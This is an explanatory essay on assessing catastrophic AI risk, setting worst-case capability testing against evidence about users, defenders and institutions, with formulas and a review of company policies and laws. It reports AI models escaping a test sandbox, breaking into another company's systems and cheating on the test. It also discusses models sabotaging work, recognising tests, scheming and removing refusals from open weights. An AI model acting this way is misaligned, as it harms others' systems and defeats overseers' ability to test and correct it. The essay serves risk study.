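# Assessing catastrophic risk from AI: testing the model alone, or also its users, defenders and institutions

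## What a catastrophic-risk assessment has to establish

Catastrophic-risk assessment is the attempt to judge whether an AI model could contribute to harm on a very large scale, and how likely that is. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other frontier AI companies assess their own models in this way, and laws in California and the European Union increasingly require it. To decide whether to release a new model, to whom, and with what restrictions, a developer needs to know whether the release would make a catastrophe more likely, and by how much.

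Most of the evidence comes from tests of the model itself. Testers give it hard problems in virology or network intrusion, often after removing its tendency to refuse, to find its worst-case capability, which is the most it can do when someone draws out its best performance. An assessment whose conclusion rests mainly on such tests is model-centric. Critics argue that the danger also depends on who would use the model, what they would achieve with it, and how well everyone else could stop them or limit the damage. Supporters answer that catastrophes depend on rare actors and extreme ability, so worst-case capability is the right thing to measure.

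### What counts as catastrophic

An assessor first has to define catastrophe, and two definitions in current use differ widely. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July 2026, applies the term to the most severe harms that advanced AI might cause, such as existential threats and "fundamental destabilization of global systems". It sets no minimum number of deaths. The closest it comes to a threshold is a footnote on newly designed chemical and biological weapons, which refers to events at least as bad as COVID-19.

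*California SB 53* (2025), an entry in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation, reproduces in full the state's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committed, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user.

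A poisoning that killed 60 people could meet the Californian test but would not come close to destabilising global systems. The choice of threshold changes how an assessor estimates the risk. Near the Californian threshold, the assessor can learn from past attacks, and a fair number of groups could attempt another. There is almost no record of attacks on the scale of a pandemic, so the estimate has to rest on reasoning about events that have not happened.

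SB 53 does not cover every harm that exceeds its numerical thresholds, though. Read literally, its clause on cyberattacks covers only a model acting without meaningful oversight, so it excludes attacks in which a criminal directs the model step by step. The law also counts single incidents, so a thousand thefts of $10 million each would not qualify as a catastrophe, although together they come to ten times the $1 billion threshold. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) encountered this mismatch between single incidents and totals in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, when they tried to derive common risk limits for the industry. Their cyber estimate starts from a worldwide total of about $500 billion a year, which they treat as only an order-of-magnitude figure.

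Biological attacks, AI-enabled hacking and loss of control get most of the attention, and the California legislature named all three in its findings. Assessors usually group biological weapons with chemical ones. They worry both that someone with modest training might make a known agent and that a well-funded team might design a new one. With cyberattacks, they fear intrusions into well-defended systems at a speed and scale that human hackers cannot match. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or stop AI systems.

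A developer's definition of catastrophe affects which threats it studies. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August report, finds it odd that the company leaves cyberattacks out of its core threats. He understands the argument that they are not catastrophic enough on their own but thinks a developer has to deal with them in practice.

The dangers can also occur together. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models undergoing a cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses the case to separate two properties that people often confuse: how capable a model is and whether it stays within bounds. These models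 were both capable and out of bounds, but an obedient model can also help a criminal, and a disobedient one can be harmless.

### Three layers of evidence

The best-known scheme for evaluating more than the model itself comes from Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues at Google DeepMind. Their 2023 paper, *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, divides safety evaluation into capability, human interaction and systemic impact. It uses misinformation as an example. A capability test can show that a model tends to produce false statements. Whether readers believe them depends on who uses the model and on details of the application, such as whether it labels synthetic content. The effect on public knowledge also depends on institutions such as fact-checkers.

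Weidinger and colleagues argue that context determines whether a capability causes harm, so capability tests are "critical, but insufficient". They took this idea from safety engineering. Engineers in industries with hazardous materials once judged the safety of a whole plant by checking how each component might fail. This worked for tightly constrained processes, but it breaks down where people and software interact with a great deal of freedom. *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) summarised the team's survey of existing evaluations in October 2023 and reported that 85.6% of them tested capability.

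The scheme needs some adjustment before it fits catastrophes. Weidinger and colleagues considered a broad range of harms, from stereotyping to environmental damage, many of which can be observed in everyday use. They concede that a system's direct effects on society may stay unknown until after deployment, and they suggest using forecasts and comparisons with similar technologies until then. For an engineered pandemic, those may be all an assessor ever has. Their outermost layer also deals mainly with AI's effects on society, so it needs to give more weight to how society responds to an attack, which heavily influences the toll.

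With those changes, the layers apply here too. The model layer is what the AI system itself can do or tends to do, apart from real users and settings. The human layer is what people achieve or fail to achieve when they use it. The societal layer consists of the defences, institutions and conditions that determine whether an attempt or a failure becomes a catastrophe.

To connect the layers, an assessor needs a threat model, which is a stated path from a particular actor or system failure to a particular harm. "A laboratory worker uses the model to produce a known toxin and releases it in a crowded building" is specific enough to examine, while "bioterrorism" is too vague. Within a threat model, uplift is how much more that person can do with AI than with the other tools available. CSIS compares the actor's position to a ladder with some rungs already in place, such as money, expertise, materials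 and access. A model that helps design an experiment may not be enough for a novice who lacks materials, but it may supply the last missing rung to a well-equipped laboratory.

Developers use safeguards to try to reduce the uplift that the wrong people get from a model. These include refusals, filters, access rules, monitoring and other measures against harmful use or behaviour. Many developers also set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which they say a model needs stronger protections. One of Anthropic's thresholds is reached when a model can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential and to use them. Whether a model has reached this capability threshold is a fact about the human layer, because it depends on how much the model helps such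 people, and a test of the model alone can only suggest the answer. A developer can set out its reasons for going ahead in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Expected harm from misuse

Where a person does harm with a model's help, the layers combine in a short formula:

expected harm per year = *A* × *p* × *H* × (1 − *m*)

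| Factor | In ordinary words | Layers that inform it |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | How many attempts people make in a year | Human; societal, through deterrence |
| *p* | The chance that an attempt succeeds | Model, human and societal |
| *H* | The harm a successful attempt does if nobody responds | Chiefly societal; model, if AI makes the weapon worse |
| *m* | The share of that harm that a response averts | Societal |

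The first three factors are common in risk management. Anterola and colleagues multiply the same three quantities for each route of attack and add up the results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, do much the same but split *A* into the number of actors and the number of attempts each one makes. Both teams include the effect of the response in the damage instead of giving it a separate factor. Separating it shows how much a society can reduce harm without changing the attacker or the model. If *m* rises from 0.8 to 0.9, the share of harm that remains falls from a fifth to a tenth, and expected harm halves, just as it would if *p* halved.

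An assessor has to keep prevention and response separate in the calculation to avoid counting the same defence twice. For example, a DNA supplier lowers *p* by refusing a suspicious order, while a health service raises *m* by distributing a vaccine after an outbreak. Defender adaptation, meaning changes by those under threat that reduce an attack's chance of success or its damage, can affect either factor. Societal resilience is the broader term for a society's ability to prevent, withstand and recover from a shock.

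The formula gives an average, which can be the same for a rare catastrophe and a steady series of smaller harms. A 1% yearly chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people has the same expected harm as a steady toll of 100 deaths a year. An assessor concerned with catastrophe therefore has to apply the formula to threat models whose harm would exceed the chosen threshold, and consider the size of the worst outcomes as well as the average.

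To find what AI contributes, the assessor computes the product twice, once with the model in the world and once without it, and subtracts:

added harm = *A*₁*p*₁*H*₁(1 − *m*₁) − *A*₀*p*₀*H*₀(1 − *m*₀)

Here the subscript 1 stands for the world with the model and 0 for the world without it. The sum over all threat models can be negative if defenders gain more from the model than attackers do. It also varies with the form of release. Anterola and colleagues scale the AI-assisted harm by an exposure factor, which they set to 1 for public access through a developer's interface. The factor is below 1 when only vetted users have access. It may exceed 1 for a model whose weights anyone can download, because people can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safety layers. These factors, like most of the other inputs to their cyber model, are their own illustrative assumptions, and the main difficulty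 is estimating real ones.

### What a capability test can settle

A capability test is mainly evidence about *p*, and it gives an upper bound rather than a value. Anterola and colleagues write the chance that a multi-step attack succeeds as a product, *p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₖ, in which each term is the chance of completing one step given that all the earlier steps succeeded. No term can exceed 1, so *p* cannot exceed the smallest term.

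Suppose, with invented figures, that an attacker has a 0.1 chance of getting the materials, then a 0.2 chance of producing the agent, then a 0.5 chance of releasing it effectively. The whole attack succeeds with probability 0.01. If tests show that a new model has expert command of the second step, they support a ceiling of 0.05 on the probability of success, which is what it would be if the model's help made production certain and the other two steps stayed as hard as before. Where the true figure lies between 0.01 and 0.05 depends on whether this attacker can apply the model's advice successfully in the lab, which only evidence about people can show. If skilled testers can get no useful help from the model with production, that step stays at 0.2 and the model adds no risk through it.

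Such a ceiling is only as reliable as the test and the threat model behind it. CSIS notes that performance varies with prompts, tools, time and the user's expertise, so a weak attempt to elicit an ability will set the ceiling too low. The ceiling can also be too low if it leaves out alternative routes to the same harm. If an intruder can enter a network either by deceiving an employee, with chance *a*, or by exploiting a software flaw, with chance *b*, the chance of getting in is 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). A model that is useless for one route can still raise the total through the other.

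AI can also change factors that a capability test barely measures. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), the companion to Murray and colleagues' paper, models nine cyberattack scenarios. AI raised the estimated risk in seven of them. The number of actors, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage per attack all contributed to the increase, and none dominated. The team call the results tentative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. Still, the pattern is a reason to doubt that a good estimate of *p* would be enough, since a model can add to the yearly harm just by leading more people to attempt attacks.

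### Marginal and absolute risk

An estimate of added harm depends on the baseline the assessor subtracts. Marginal risk is the risk a system adds to what existing tools and other developers' systems already create. Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) uses "absolute risk" to mean the risk across the whole industry if all developers had similar models and practices. If five companies release equally capable models, each can truthfully report that its model adds little to the risk from the other four, even though the five together may add a great deal.

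Anthropic cites this collective problem as its reason for changing its scaling policy. Earlier versions committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever its competitors did. The policy now separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the industry. It uses "remaining absolute risk" to mean the risk left after the company's own protections, not the industry-wide risk.

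SB 53 sets its own baseline. The law excludes risk from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). A developer may therefore discount information that an attacker could find in a library, but it cannot discount information on the grounds that a rival's chatbot would have provided it too.

### Why loss of control needs a different breakdown

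The misuse formula assumes an attacker who uses the model as a tool and whose attempts one could in principle count. When the system itself is the source of the failure, *A* has no obvious meaning. The risk then depends on the model's own tendencies, the access people have given it, and how closely they watch it.

Anthropic's February report illustrates this with sabotage, in which a model uses its position inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions. Anthropic would consider serious sabotage very unlikely if models could not reliably carry out complex technical tasks and people reviewed their work closely. It would consider sabotage highly plausible if models routinely ran important technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, though the likelihood would also depend on the models' goals and on monitoring. The same model could be used in either setting,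 so no test of the model alone can distinguish them.

The harm is also less direct. A model that skews the results of safety research may injure nobody that year but still raise the odds of a later disaster. Anthropic reasons that if sabotage raises the probability of a global catastrophe by 50% of its previous value, it carries about half the expected harm of the original risk. The evidence may also be unsound, because a capable model might recognise a test and behave differently in it. Pathogens and computer viruses do not pose this difficulty.

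Misalignment is, roughly, a model's acting on aims its developer did not intend. For these reasons, Anthropic's August report expresses the risk from misalignment as the product of the probability that it occurs, the expected harm if it does, and the fraction of that harm that goes unmitigated. The last term corresponds to 1 − *m*. Mowshowitz accepts this factoring as an accounting identity, "if you could measure these things".

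## The case for deciding on worst-case capability alone

A simpler approach, for anyone who doubts that an assessor can measure all these factors, is to find out the most the model can do and decide on that alone. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, proposed an early version of this idea. Its rule of thumb is that developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. Extreme harm here means, for instance, tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

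The rule assumes that an attempt will come, which spares the assessor the considerable work of estimating *A*, the number of attempts per year. Shevlane and colleagues made this assumption because regulators were then concentrating on applications, as in the draft EU AI Act's list of high-risk uses, while a general-purpose model with dangerous abilities could do great harm through an application that looked harmless.

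They did not think capability tests were enough, and asked for separate tests of a model's propensity to do harm. They called evaluation necessary but not sufficient, and the first limitation they listed was that risk depends on how a system interacts with a complex world. Their rule of thumb supports deciding on worst-case capability alone only with further premises. The strongest version of the argument is as follows.

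1. One capable attacker can cause a catastrophe. Studies of ordinary users therefore reveal little, because the person who matters is almost certainly not in the sample.
2. When harm is extreme and irreversible, nobody gets to learn from the first mistake, so a decision needs an upper bound on the danger. A model stripped of its refusals supplies one.
3. Nobody can recall released weights, and safeguards can fail. A capability outlasts whatever conditions the developer attached to the release.
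4. Defences change more slowly than models. Defenders who have adapted to one model soon face a better one.
5. A developer controls its model and does not control society, so it should judge the thing it can change.
6. In loss of control the dangerous actor is the model itself, and no study of human attackers would reveal the danger.

If all this is right, a developer should release a model when its worst-case capability is low enough and hold it back otherwise, whatever anyone learns about users, defenders or institutions.

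### One capable attacker

Average results for ordinary users can hide a serious risk from a few people. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million people use a model and it makes no difference to any of them except ten, who have the skill and the wish to mount an attack. If the model raises each one's chance of success from 1% to 10%, the expected number of successful attacks rises by 0.9. Averaged over all users, that increase is less than one in a million, and no survey of a representative sample would detect it. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) criticises safety evaluations for testing models without regard to who uses them and for what purpose. A study of typical users would address that criticism but would still miss the ten potential attackers.

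The number of attackers, their skill and their chances of success are all facts about the human layer. One attacker is enough only if that attacker exists, wants mass harm and succeeds. If *n* people try independently and each has a chance *p* of succeeding, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With fifty attackers, that is about 5% when *p* is 0.001 and more than 99% when *p* is 0.1. Capability tests can put a ceiling on *p*, but they don't measure *n*. Shevlane and colleagues observe in a footnote that even well-resourced terrorist groups set on extreme harm often fail. The premise that one attacker is enough is therefore a good reason to distrust averages over users, but not to ignore evidence about likely attackers, such as trials that compare what novices and experts achieve with a model's help.

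Testing for the worst case still requires assumptions about the attacker, since a worst case is always the worst that a particular attacker could do. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University, collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' published safety policies. Magic describes someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing power. Others refer to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia describe no attacker at all. These gaps affect test results because a tester has to decide, for example, whether a model passes a task if it succeeds once in five attempts or once in a hundred, and Zhang points out that the right choice depends on how much time and money the attacker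 has.

### What an upper bound can decide

Suppose a release would bring a benefit *B* but has a probability *p* of causing a loss *L*. Nobody knows *p*, but testers have shown that it is at most *u*. If *uL* is smaller than *B*, the release is worthwhile whatever *p* is, and further research into attackers and defenders would not change the decision. If *uL* is larger than *B*, the bound does not settle whether to release, because *p* could be anywhere between zero and *u*. A very cautious developer might refuse to release in every such case, but it would then treat a model that greatly improves an attacker's chances the same as one that barely affects them.

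OpenAI relied on a low ceiling on the model's worst-case capability when it released gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download, in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company team acted as an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. The team trained away the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity. The original model scored zero on one set of biological questions because it refused to answer, while the altered version outscored human experts. A test that left the refusals in place would have greatly underestimated the model's worst-case capability.

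The altered model still fell well short of experts at finding faults in laboratory protocols. Overall it did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" capability threshold. In biology it matched or slightly outperformed the best open-weight models from other developers. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights, and the team did not have to estimate how many terrorists might download them.

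Even so, the result depended on more than the model. OpenAI's biological threshold, like Anthropic's, depends on how much a model would help novices. Part of the reassurance also came from comparing gpt-oss with models that rivals had already released. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they did not give the rival models the same extra training and so underestimated their worst-case capabilities. The comparison therefore probably overstates what gpt-oss added.

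Low bounds are becoming harder to establish for the strongest models. Anthropic's February 2026 report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of the company's entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an outside assessment by a research nonprofit, the model scored too close to the top on most of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be informative. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. The company had similar trouble with weapons, and warned in a passage quoted by Zhang that ruling out the next capability threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible". Once every leading model exceeds the bound, the test no longer distinguishes between them, even if they differ greatly in how much they would help an attacker.

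The ceiling can also be too low if testers fail to draw out the model's best performance. Shevlane and colleagues recall that GPT-3 had been in use for many months before researchers found that prompting it to reason in steps significantly improved its performance. An attacker may therefore get more out of a model than its testers did. Zhang reports that David Krueger, a professor of machine learning at the research institute Mila, told the Canadian House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". Retraining a model as an attacker might, as OpenAI did, narrows the gap between the model's measured and maximum performance but does not close it. A developer that treats the result as a ceiling has to add a margin for what its testers missed, and has to judge how large that margin should be.

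### Releases that nobody can undo

The model-centric argument is most persuasive when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers produced by training. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give the reasons in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, written on behalf of Concordia AI, a safety and governance organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. A developer can always release the weights later, but once it has done so it cannot take them back or see what people do with the copies. A skilled team can remove the model's refusals and post the altered version for people without that skill to run. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most a well-resourced actor could get out of it, and to set the danger threshold at a lower level of capability than for a model they host themselves.

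Yet the same framework's thresholds depend on more than capability, including the setting in which people use the model, the likely sources of threat, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model can therefore be acceptable to release in one year and unacceptable in another.

The misuse formula shows why irreversibility makes these other factors more important. Over the life of a release, the expected harm is a sum over years:

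lifetime harm = Σₜ *A*ₜ*p*ₜ*H*ₜ(1 − *m*ₜ)

A developer that hosts its model can stop the risk from accumulating by withdrawing access, but if it has published the weights, the risk continues to accumulate for as long as anyone keeps a copy and can run it. Over those years, attackers may find better tools for using the model, and defenders may patch the weaknesses it exploits. A capability test on the day of release measures only part of the risk in the first period. To account for the permanence of publishing the weights, a developer also has to forecast the risk in later periods, and most of the information it needs for that is about things other than the model.

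The claim that safeguards can fail also needs some qualification. Refusals are easy to remove, but retraining cannot quickly teach a model what it never learned. Tse and colleagues cite recent studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far better than models patched after training, although a user could still supply the missing information from outside. OpenAI, however, cut several biological data sets for gpt-oss by about half, and Wallace and colleagues found no substantial effect on the model's performance in biology. Halving the data is a much weaker measure than removing it, so the two findings may be compatible. Filtering changes the capability itself, so a worst-case test measures its effect in either case, which is a point in favour of testing the model.

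Developers can also postpone publishing a model's weights, which is irreversible. Z.AI, citing dual-use risks, first let vetted security partners evaluate its model GLM-5.3 in controlled settings, then gave wider access through its own interface, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Until then, it could still halt the release, and it could learn things from the earlier stages that no test before release would have revealed.

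### Slow defences and the developer's control

Defenders often lag behind attackers. In cybersecurity an attacker needs only one exploit that works, while the defender has to guard every route, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts leaned towards an advantage for attackers, at least in the short term. Slow progress in defence is a reason to expect no improvement, but it does not justify leaving defences out by setting *m* at zero, as some would conclude. A defence that changes slowly is easier to measure than one that changes fast. If hospitals and network operators will be no better prepared next year than they are now, the assessor can enter today's *m* in the formula with some confidence.

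Some defences may not need to improve as models do. *Thoughts on governing catastrophic AI misuse risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes starting with controls on the physical steps needed to make a biological weapon, such as synthesising DNA and obtaining specialised equipment and controlled materials. These controls could work largely regardless of how capable models become, whether their weights are open, and how well their safeguards hold. This assumes that attackers will still need those steps. If better models helped people avoid them, the controls would weaken as models improved, and only research into that particular route could establish whether this was happening.

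A developer should know the state of the society into which it releases a model, even though it does not control that society. Besides whether to release the model, it decides when, to whom, with what monitoring, and whether to warn defenders first, and good choices on all of these depend on conditions outside the company. Governments also make decisions about models, and they do control part of the societal layer. For example, they can require DNA suppliers to screen orders.

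### When the model is the actor

Testing the model alone seems easiest to justify for loss of control, since no outside attacker is involved. If tests show that a model cannot carry out a complex plan even at its most capable, that is again enough to settle the question, because it could not carry one out against its developer. If the model is more capable than that, the risk also depends on its tendencies, access and oversight.

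Anthropic has already moved in this direction by committing to write sabotage risk reports for all its future models above a certain level of capability. It said this was partly to avoid relying on "difficult and subjective" assessments of what the models can do. According to the report on Claude Opus 4.6, the risk of sabotage is very low but not negligible.

Even a claim that a model cannot do something depends on the setting. Google DeepMind wrote a safety case arguing that its model was incapable of scheming, which means pursuing hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that outside reviewers could not tell whether "the model" meant only the language model or also the software around it, its long-term memory, its tools and its filters. The case covered use of the model inside the company, but did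 not fully describe which teams would use it, for what purposes and under what oversight. A language model that could not scheme by itself might be able to with a memory that persists between tasks, so the claim has no definite meaning unless it specifies what the system includes.

*AI Safety* (2026) separates model-level failures, which concern how a model interprets and pursues a goal, from system-level failures, which are weaknesses in the software, permissions and oversight through which it acts. Calling the model "the dangerous actor" draws attention to model-level failures, but a model needs some system-level failures to do damage.

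### Can safety be a property of a model?

The best-known objection to this approach is *AI safety is not a model property*, published in March 2024 by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They argue that, with a few exceptions, questions about safety are meaningful only in a specified context. They are concerned mainly with misuse and reason that a model lacks information about what its output is for.

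Phishing is their clearest example. A phishing email may tell the recipient that a project has an urgent deadline and that the details are behind a link. The text is ordinary, and the malicious content is on the linked web page, which the attacker doesn't need to show the model. The only way to make a model refuse all phishing emails is to make it refuse to write emails. They make the same argument about biology. Most of what an attacker would ask concerns synthetic biology in general, so to guarantee that a model never helps a bioterrorist, developers would have to make it refuse all bioengineering requests. A model that refused only some of them would still help some attackers and would also turn away some legitimate users.

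They make an exception for content that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as child sexual abuse material, which they say models should refuse to produce. They also say that their argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias than to misuse. But in general they want defences, such as email scanners and lists of blocked addresses, at the places where attackers use a model's output.

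Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is chiefly against relying on a model's refusals. Someone who wants to decide on worst-case capability can agree with all of it, and removes the refusals before testing for much the same reason. The disagreement is over what the test result means. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that testers should not expect to learn whether people can misuse a model, because the answer is always yes. That is too strong for catastrophic harms. A model that cannot help with any step toward making a pathogen, whatever tools and instructions people give it, cannot help in any context, so its inability is a property of the model. Their argument becomes stronger as models improve, because a model that can help may be dangerous with one user and harmless with another, and testers cannot distinguish these cases from the test result.

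Part of their biological argument is out of date. In 2024 they could say that alarming information was already easy to find online and that the hard parts were materials, laboratory work and dissemination. *How to solve AI biosecurity* describes how quickly developers' judgements then changed. By April 2025 OpenAI was describing its models as close to its high-risk level, and the following month Anthropic activated stronger protections.

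Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that developers have an incentive not to look for the worst case. A developer that finds its model producing dangerous text can train the behaviour away and avoid bad press. But if it builds the most powerful hacking system it can from its own model, it may discover a danger it can't prevent, and would then have to admit to releasing the model anyway. Deciding on worst-case capability requires someone to search hard for the worst case, and the developer, which has the best access, has a motive to search half-heartedly. OpenAI's work on gpt-oss shows that a developer can search in earnest, but the company could comfortably act on the result. Narayanan and Kapoor would give the task to third parties and use the findings as early warning for defenders.

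Cullen O'Keefe, who writes about AI and law, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor in May 2024 with "AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property", a post in *Jural Networks*. O'Keefe accepts a number of their points but objects to the blanket claim, because the best place to intervene is sometimes the model and sometimes the surrounding system or the conditions of use, and finding it takes care in each case. The two sides are closer than their titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor also say that aligning models is not useless. One of their footnotes offers a way to choose where to intervene. A model cannot determine whether the person in an intimate image consented, so the only sure protection is to refuse all such images. They consider this worthwhile because the lost uses matter less than those that would be lost by refusing to write emails. By the same reasoning, a narrow refusal in virology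 could be worth having if it inconvenienced a few hundred researchers and stopped one attack.

Two weeks later, O'Keefe also argued that wide access to a technology can increase risk even if the technology favours defence. An average advantage for defenders offers little reassurance if one successful attack in a thousand is catastrophic. This bears on a view that Narayanan and Kapoor take from the cybersecurity community, that it is better for everyone to have offensive tools than for only attackers to have them.

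Wybitul (2025) also notes that the same output can be harmful or harmless depending on who asked for it and why, and proposes using that information in safety decisions. For example, a company that had verified a user as a vaccine researcher could answer questions it would refuse from a stranger. This answers the objection that a model cannot see context, but it depends on a system outside the model that is absent when people run the weights on their own computers.

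### Upstream and downstream safety

Safety engineers have long assessed components without knowing where they will be used. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) compares safety engineering with the assessment of frontier models. Downstream safety, the traditional kind, examines a system in the setting where it will be used. For example, a humanoid robot in a care home works close to frail people who move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can exert. In a factory, maintenance staff are most at risk, and the main protection may be switching off the robot's autonomy before they approach. Upstream safety, which frontier developers practise, examines a model's general capabilities before anyone has chosen an application.

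A car industry standard similarly allows engineers to assess a part, called a "safety element out of context", independently of the vehicle it will go into. McDermid and colleagues found this difficult in practice. One of them advised on an electric motor that a manufacturer might fit to every wheel, to the rear axle only, or in some other combination, and analysing all the possible arrangements was harder than analysing an actual design. A general-purpose model has far more possible uses than a motor.

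They also doubt that scores from upstream tests mean much by themselves. Traditional engineers may aim for no more than one dangerous failure in a million hours of operation, whereas attempts to get past a model's safeguards can have success rates in the tens of per cent. Whether such a rate is acceptable depends on what follows from a success, and developers' frameworks largely leave that out.

Experiments on ordinary uses support the engineers' view. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested models on radiology questions under different conditions, such as with and without supporting evidence. The conditions of use explained more of the variation in high-risk errors than the choice of model family. To reduce these errors, a hospital would learn more from studying its own set-up than from comparing developers' scores.

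Catastrophic misuse differs from these cases in a way that favours upstream testing, because an attacker looks for the conditions in which the model is most dangerous. A hospital chooses its set-up to avoid harm, and an engineer can insist on the conditions that make a motor safe. For misuse, it makes sense to test the model under the worst conditions an attacker could find. McDermid and colleagues allow for this by comparing the thresholds in Google DeepMind's framework to what aviation engineers call particular risks, such as an engine that bursts and severs power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. The consequences of such events are too wide for the usual analysis of one component at a time. They conclude that upstream safety is a tributary of downstream safety, because it supplies information about how models fail, and also "a river in its own right", because people use general-purpose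 models directly as well as through specialised products.

Still, an attacker controls only some of the conditions. He can choose the prompts, tools and timing, and can retrain a model if he has its weights, but he cannot control whether a supplier screens his DNA order or how soon a hospital recognises the first cases.

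## What company frameworks and laws require assessors to examine

Whether an assessor has to examine such conditions depends mostly on the developer's own written framework. Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted something similar. Lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union then drew on these documents for their own rules.

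METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve developers' frameworks. Their shared elements include capability thresholds, drawing out a model's full abilities, testing on a set schedule, and halting development if protections are not ready. They do not include estimating how well people outside the company could stop an attack or limit its damage. The newest frameworks go further than the ones METR compared, though not all in the same direction.

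### From thresholds to Risk Reports at Anthropic

Anthropic's first policy defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. The company committed to pause if a model was about to reach a level before the protections for that level were ready. The policy therefore depended almost entirely on capability tests, and it set many of their details in advance, including an interval of three months between rounds and a sixfold buffer in scale between the tested model and the next threshold.

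A year later, Anthropic (2026) used its running notes on the policy to list where it had fallen short. One round of tests had finished three days late. Some tests had left out basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as prompting it to reason in steps or taking the best of several answers, and the tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer. The company thought the resulting risk was minimal, but concluded that the three-month interval had led its teams to favour frequent testing over thorough testing.

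Version 2.0, released in October 2024, replaced the prescribed tests with a more general duty to make the case that a model was far enough from each threshold. Testers now had to match the effort they expected from adversaries, so they needed some idea of who those adversaries were.

In a minor amendment in May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of people its security standard had to stop. The change depended entirely on reasoning about how people would get access to the model, which no test of the model could have checked. In Anthropic's main threat model for weapons, large numbers of users had access to a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of getting round them) than through theft. Anthropic concluded that the few employees who might be able to steal the model would not change the risk much.

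Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. It was a complete rewrite, prompted by the fact that overall risk "depends on the actions of multiple AI developers, not just one". If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

The rewrite introduced Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Developers already issued system cards, which accompany new models and describe their test results and safeguards. A Risk Report must also combine these into a judgement of the risk. Under version 3.4, the company must explain how it chose its threat models, what evidence it has about each model's abilities and behaviour, and how well its protections work. It must then assess the remaining risk under each threat model and the overall risk, and say whether the benefits justify it. The reports also cover some models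 that only Anthropic's staff use.

The thresholds now describe people in some detail. For new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, the assessor has to imagine a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes, and judge whether the model could replace a specialist whom the team would have had to recruit, from a pool of a few hundred, if it had only the best AI of 2023. Testers can compare the model's advice with a specialist's, but judging whether the team could then build a working weapon means assessing the human layer.

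Defenders and institutions get much less attention. A Risk Report does not have to cover the state of public health, the readiness of network operators or the likely speed of a response. Anthropic can choose to cover them under a heading for other factors "material to our risk analysis". The company also says it will identify the most worrying routes to a novel weapon and give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to them early.

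Anthropic widened the assessment but dropped its pause commitment in the same rewrite. Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about this, because they thought a pause would have been a credible sign of serious danger, whereas a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk and still justifies a release would not provoke the same reaction. They became more positive on closer study, partly because they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it would have triggered very costly protections or a halt.

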